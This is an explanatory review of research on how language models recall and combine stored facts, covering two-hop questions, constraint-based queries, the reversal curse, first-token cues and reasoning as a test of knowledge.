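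Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for the model and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. The service through which he ran the model could in principle have hidden some reasoning, but he puts the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a little under 10 per cent. He also limited responses to 20 tokens, and removing the limit made little difference.

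Scores also depended on the choice of facts. On a set of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 improved from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53 per cent. The ranking of models can therefore depend on which facts a benchmark covers, and a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Two lookups side by side

Greenblatt also tested questions in which neither fact depends on the other, such as the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. The AI researcher Leo Gao had predicted in January 2023 that future models would still struggle with such questions without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the uranium and Euler question correctly in all 128 attempts.

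The difficulty returned when the sum had to serve as a cue for another lookup:

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element whose atomic number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 saw each question five times, and Gemini received filler. The second set left out facts about atomic numbers, but sums that included an atomic number were about as easy for Gemini as the others. The models can therefore look up two facts in one pass and add them. But Opus 4.5 almost always fails when it has to use the sum to retrieve another fact, even though it knows the elements' atomic numbers well.

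### Facts in the prompt

If the prompt contains the facts, a model can answer a two-hop question by matching entries in the text instead of recalling them. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with every possible value for each step, such as a list of Nobel winners by year. With the question and tables repeated, the model got all two-step and three-step chains right, and more than 75 per cent of four-step chains. Because it only had to match entries, it could solve chains that were far too long for it when the facts came from its weights.

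With ordinary documents, finding the relevant ones can become the main problem. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on prompts containing 18 documents. They placed the two documents with the facts needed for the answer in the first, middle or last third of the prompt.

Accuracy depended on which third the two documents were in, but hardly on the distance between them within a third. On questions based on Wikipedia, Ministral 8B answered 29.7 per cent correctly when both documents were in the first third and 18.7 per cent when both were in the middle. With one in each, it scored 21.5 per cent, below the average of those two scores. The team calls this the weakest-link effect, because the document that is harder to find seems to limit the result.

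Some of the effect arises because the model needs both documents. If it finds each one independently, the chance of finding both is the product of the two separate chances, so the expected score for the mixed placement is the square root of 29.7 times 18.7, or 23.6 per cent. The actual score is between that and the 18.7 per cent for the weaker position, so the weaker document matters more than independence would predict but doesn't fully determine the result.

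Telling the models which two documents to use raised accuracy on these questions by 5 to 11 percentage points when both were in the last third, so the models had evidently overlooked documents they could use. The instruction also removed the need to search the other 16, so the gain may include some help with combining the facts. Without any documents, accuracy fell almost to zero, which confirms that the models were reading the answers rather than recalling them.

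The team argues that the compositionality gap is often a failure to attend to the right evidence, which may be true when the evidence is in the prompt. But in Balesni and colleagues' main experiment, the models recalled each fact when asked for it separately, and the prompt contained no document they could have overlooked.

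## Questions with several constraints, and facts that one cue fails to retrieve

A two-hop question leaves out the cue for its second lookup. The prompt "The basketball player who spent the 1994 season in minor-league baseball is" contains all its cues, but a memory that uses names as keys is still poorly suited to completing it. Such a memory can retrieve Michael Jordan's sports from his name, but here the model has to retrieve his name from facts about him.

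### Two descriptions and one name

Neither description matches the key for "Michael Jordan", so the model can use them only if it has associations in the reverse direction, from a description to the people who fit it.

Additive recall could in principle find the person who fits both. In the earlier five-word example, each cue added 3 to the logits of the words that fitted it, and "basketball" got a probability of 0.83 against four rivals. Suppose now that each description fits 500 people besides Jordan. He gets a logit of 6, a thousand rivals get 3, and his probability is

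$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 1000\,e^3} \approx 0.02$$

Jordan still ranks first, but a very famous rival whose name gets an extra 4 for fame would overtake him. Each description would have to add about 8.5 to bring Jordan's probability back to 0.83.

A separate entry for each pair of descriptions would avoid this competition, but it would require many more entries. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, so 10,000 people with ten attributes each would need 450,000 entries on top of the 100,000 for single facts. The model would presumably learn an entry for a pair only if its training text often mentioned both descriptions together with the name.

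### Attention to the constraints

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) treat a factual question as a set of constraints and count an answer as correct only if it meets all of them. They tested three Llama-2 models on ten datasets, three of which have two constraints per question. For one of these, they asked for a Nobel Prize winner born in a given city, covering 645 cities and putting the constraints in both orders. They began the model's answer with "Yes, the person's name is".

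The models met the two constraints at very different rates:

| Question | Constraint | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize winner from a city | Won a Nobel Prize | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| | Born in the city | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| Book by an author from a period | Written by the author | 38% | 25% | 32% |
| | Published in the period | 11% | 8% | 16% |
| Word with given first and last letters | First letter | 93% | 89% | 85% |
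| | Last letter | 23% | 27% | 32% |

(The paper also gives the 70B model an overall success rate of 21 per cent on the Nobel questions, which is impossible if only 16 per cent of its answers meet the city constraint.)

Every question in this dataset asks for a Nobel winner, so the model can meet that constraint by naming any famous laureate, but very few names fit a small town such as Cluny. The gap between 74 and 16 per cent therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the city. More generally, the team found that models did worse when fewer answers fitted the question, and better when the question was about someone well known.

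It is also unclear whether the models failed to combine the constraints or lacked the facts. A useful control would be to ask the models where the laureate was born and which prize he or she won. If a model that failed to name the laureate answered both questions correctly, it would have the facts but be unable to use them to retrieve the name. Measuring the compositionality gap allows this kind of distinction for chains, but the Nobel dataset has no such control.

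Yuksekgonul and colleagues then tried to predict errors from attention with a classifier called SAT Probe. It estimates the probability that the answer will meet a constraint from how strongly the final position attends to that constraint's tokens in every head and layer. For two constraints, it multiplies the two estimates. They scored it by how often it rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50 per cent is chance. For the 70B model, SAT Probe scored 84 per cent for books, 71 per cent for Nobel winners and 77 per cent for words. The model's own confidence in its answer scored 76, 75 and 66 per cent, respectively.

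Correct answers generally came with more attention to the constraints, but this is only a correlation. In a separate test on basketball players, attention also predicted how well known a player was. Weak attention to a constraint may therefore be a sign that the model knows little about it, in which case attending more strongly wouldn't help. Feed-forward layers may retrieve nothing useful at the name of a city, which would leave attention heads little to collect there. The team did not study these layers, so the experiment can't show whether this happens.

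### Filtering an author's books

*KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, such as all books by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980. Each question gives the author and adds one or two constraints on the title or date. These questions should suit a memory keyed by subject better than the Nobel questions do, because the author's name is a natural key for the books and the other constraints only have to filter them.

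The results for GPT-3.5 with one added constraint were:

| Condition | Listed books not by the author | By the author, constraint met | By the author, constraint broken | Lists fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 20% | 44% | 36% | 7% |
| Model first lists all the author's books | 44% | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| Prompt contains all the author's books | 0% | 68% | 32% | 15% |

When the prompt listed all the author's books, the model didn't have to recall any titles, but almost a third of the books it gave still broke the constraint. Much of the failure therefore comes from filtering the books. Some constraints concern a title's first letter or word count, so part of the difficulty may be spelling and counting. Asking the model to write its own list first made the results worse, because it added many books that the author hadn't written. GPT-4 did better on every measure, but in every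 condition, fewer than 35 per cent of its lists were fully correct.

Abdin and colleagues report similar results for questions with two added constraints. The benchmark does not isolate the effect of a second constraint, however, because adding one also leaves fewer right answers. They measure this as

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{S}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of books by the author and $S$ the number that fit. The average is 0.67 with one added constraint and 0.87 with two, so about 33 and 13 per cent of the books fit. A single constraint on the first letter of the title has a value of 0.90, which makes it narrower than the average pair. A fair comparison would match questions on $\kappa$ and vary only the number of constraints.

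The KITAB prompts also asked the models to give a brief reason before each book, so the benchmark measures recall with some written reasoning. All the models in these two studies are from 2023 or earlier. Greenblatt found that newer models do much better than GPT-4 on two-hop questions, which suggests that the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### Facts that work in one direction

The model may fail on the Nobel questions before it has any facts to combine, because it can't recall people from their birthplaces. Biographies usually name the person first and the birthplace later, and Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

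*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how the researchers paired made-up names and descriptions at random and fine-tuned models on the resulting sentences, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some of these people, and the description always came first for others. When the researchers gave a model the second part of a sentence and asked for the first, it was no more likely to produce the right words than random ones.

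The key-value account explains this well. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the example, training adjusts the layers at "Barrington" to supply information about the film, but nothing in the sentence trains the layers at the film's title to supply the director's name. The best cue for the fact is therefore whichever part came first in training. ROME's edits also worked in only one direction.

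Later work found exceptions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in text. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80 per cent of the time, while Llama got none right. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few items are very common and most are rare. A famous fact probably appears in both orders somewhere in the training text, but an obscure one may appear in only one. To address this, they train the model on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, this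 led to much better performance on reversal tasks than standard training.

Reverse training changes what the model has to predict without changing its architecture. So the architecture doesn't prevent a model from retrieving a fact in both directions, though this doesn't show whether the model then stores the fact twice. To name a laureate born in Cluny, a model trained in the usual way may need two reversed facts, and the one about the obscure birthplace is more likely to be missing.

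### Supplying the first token

A model may also have a fact in the right direction and still answer wrongly. People sometimes have a word on the tip of their tongue and can say it once they hear its first sound. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar cue on language models by writing the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's response and letting the model continue.

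They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and asked for an immediate answer without written reasoning. The main results exclude answers that consist of a single token, since the cue would then be the whole answer. The largest set of English questions was TriviaQA, and NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google:

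| Model | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with cue | NQ-Open | NQ-Open with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 54.1% | 75.5% | 24.2% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.0% | 92.2% | 43.9% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77.0% | 89.2% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 90.9% | 94.9% | 53.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 83.2% | 91.6% | 44.6% | 60.4% |

The cue helped every model on every set of questions, including a set in seven languages. Across the English sets, it corrected between 40 and 50 per cent of the errors in all but the three weakest models. It also made some right answers wrong, 5.5 per cent of them for Llama-3.1 8B. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched an author's labels for 93 per cent of a sample of 200. The grader wrongly marked more answers as incorrect with the cue than without it, so lenient grading doesn't explain the gains.

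The cue's effect inside the model is less clear. Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and is given the cue "P". Attention can carry information about the question to the feed-forward layers at "P", so these layers might perform a conjunctive lookup, in which the question and the letter together retrieve "Paris" when the question alone did not.

But the cue could work without any new retrieval. Suppose that the model initially gives London a probability of 0.90, Paris 0.04 and Prague 0.01, and that no other likely answer begins with "P". Once the answer has to begin with that letter, the probability of Paris becomes

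$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.01} = 0.8$$

The question had already retrieved Paris weakly, and the cue only removed London. This would explain why the cue worked best when the model already ranked the right token highly. It corrected 66 per cent of errors when that token ranked second to fifth, and 30 per cent when it ranked below 1,000th.

### Does the first token give the answer away?

Someone who has never learned where the 1900 Olympics took place might guess Paris from the letter "P". Sok and colleagues ran several controls meant to address this kind of guessing, but only some of them do.

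A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. In the Llama-3.1 models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points, and in the 8B model a neutral opening ("Given the question, my answer is:") changed it by less than one point. So starting the response for the model isn't enough to produce the gain. But none of these openings contains information about the right answer, so these comparisons can't measure how much of the gain comes from such information.

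Another control sorted cues by how many different answers in the question set begin with them. If the model only used the cue to guess, a cue that fits a single answer should help most. The team looked at cases where the right start was not among the model's own likely first tokens. They measured how much more accurate the cue made the model than the best of those likely tokens did:

| Answers that share the first token | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
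|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.4 points | +8.1 points |
| 2 to 5 | +15.8 points | +14.3 points |
| 6 to 20 | +15.3 points | +10.3 points |
| 21 or more | +0.6 points | +1.6 points |

The advantage is not largest for cues that fit only one answer. However, the number of answers that fit each cue was counted across the whole question set, and the question itself rules out most of them. For example, many answers begin with "P", but few of those are Olympic host cities. Cues that fit more than 20 answers gave almost no advantage, and longer first tokens, which reveal more of the answer, helped more, as one would expect if the information in a cue matters.

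The most informative control tested each question with both the right first token of its answer and a wrong one. The team paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and swapped the first tokens of their answers. They then compared cases where the model had assigned the right and wrong tokens about equal probability. Each token was right for one question and wrong for the other, so a difference could not arise just because some tokens are always easy to continue.

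The right start and the wrong start both usually made the model change its answer. But in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model, it continued the right start with more confidence than the wrong one, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is good evidence that the models have some relevant knowledge that they fail to use.

It is weaker evidence that they have stored the exact fact. A right start has at least one completion that fits everything in the question, while a wrong start may have none. For that reason, a model that only associates the 1900 Olympics with France could be more confident after "P" than after "L". The first token in effect adds another constraint, and loose associations may then be enough to find an answer that meets all the constraints.

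The models also can't easily find the right start by themselves. For Llama-3.1 8B, the team tried all 36 letters and digits as first characters and used the model's own probabilities to choose among the resulting answers. Accuracy rose only from 50.0 to 52.2 per cent, although at least one of the 36 answers was right for 64 per cent of the questions. The model usually assigned a higher probability to its original wrong start.

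El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, restricted the whole answer, not just its first token, to the objects that a knowledge base lists for the relation, such as all the football teams that anyone has played for. Llama-3.1-70B's score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, rose from 32.3 to 46.0 per cent.

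The restriction removes every candidate that fits the subject but not the relation, so it acts like a perfect version of the relation heads in additive recall. But El Hamdani and colleagues attribute much of the gain to wording. In one case, the unrestricted model answered "marble" but the grader expected "Tuckahoe marble". The candidate list can also supply such details, so the study is better evidence of overly strict grading than of failed retrieval.

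### Reasoning as a second test of what the model knows

To separate missing knowledge from failed recall, researchers need a second way to test whether a model has a fact. Sok and colleagues let the model reason in writing through each question 16 times and counted the fact as present if any answer was right. They took this test from a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that failed recall limits the factual accuracy of frontier models more than missing facts do.

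Their counts make it possible to sort the errors that Llama 3.1 made without reasoning or a cue:

| What corrected the error | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Both the cue and reasoning | 36% | 29% |
| Reasoning only | 24% | 18% |
| The cue only | 11% | 18% |
| Neither | 30% | 35% |

Reasoning led to the right answer at least once for 59 per cent of the 8B model's errors and 47 per cent of the 70B model's. The cue corrected about 60 per cent of these errors, but only 27 per cent of the rest for the 8B model and 34 per cent for the 70B model. Since reasoning used no part of the right answer, this overlap supports the idea that many errors are failures of recall.

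Allowing 16 attempts makes the test easy to pass, though. A model that guesses right one time in ten has an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. Guessing can't fully explain the results, because the Gemma 3 models did much worse in 16 attempts without reasoning than in 16 with it. But a model can also use reasoning to work out an answer it never stored, for example by eliminating alternatives. Accuracy on a single attempt with reasoning also remained well below accuracy with the cue, so having the knowledge somewhere in the model did not make the answer reliable.

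A wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the feed-forward layers. The fact may be stored but require a different cue, or the model may retrieve it too weakly for it to outscore other answers. Written reasoning could help in either case, by adding words that serve as new cues or by raising the score of an answer that the model had already retrieved.

Researchers could use an intervention to help distinguish these possibilities for the first-token cue. They could record the feed-forward outputs at "P" when it follows a different question, then insert them at "P" in the Olympics question. If the model still completed "Paris", its answer would not depend on those layers combining the letter with this question. If it didn't, researchers could measure the non-linear excess to see whether the two cues had interacted in those layers or their effects had only added up.
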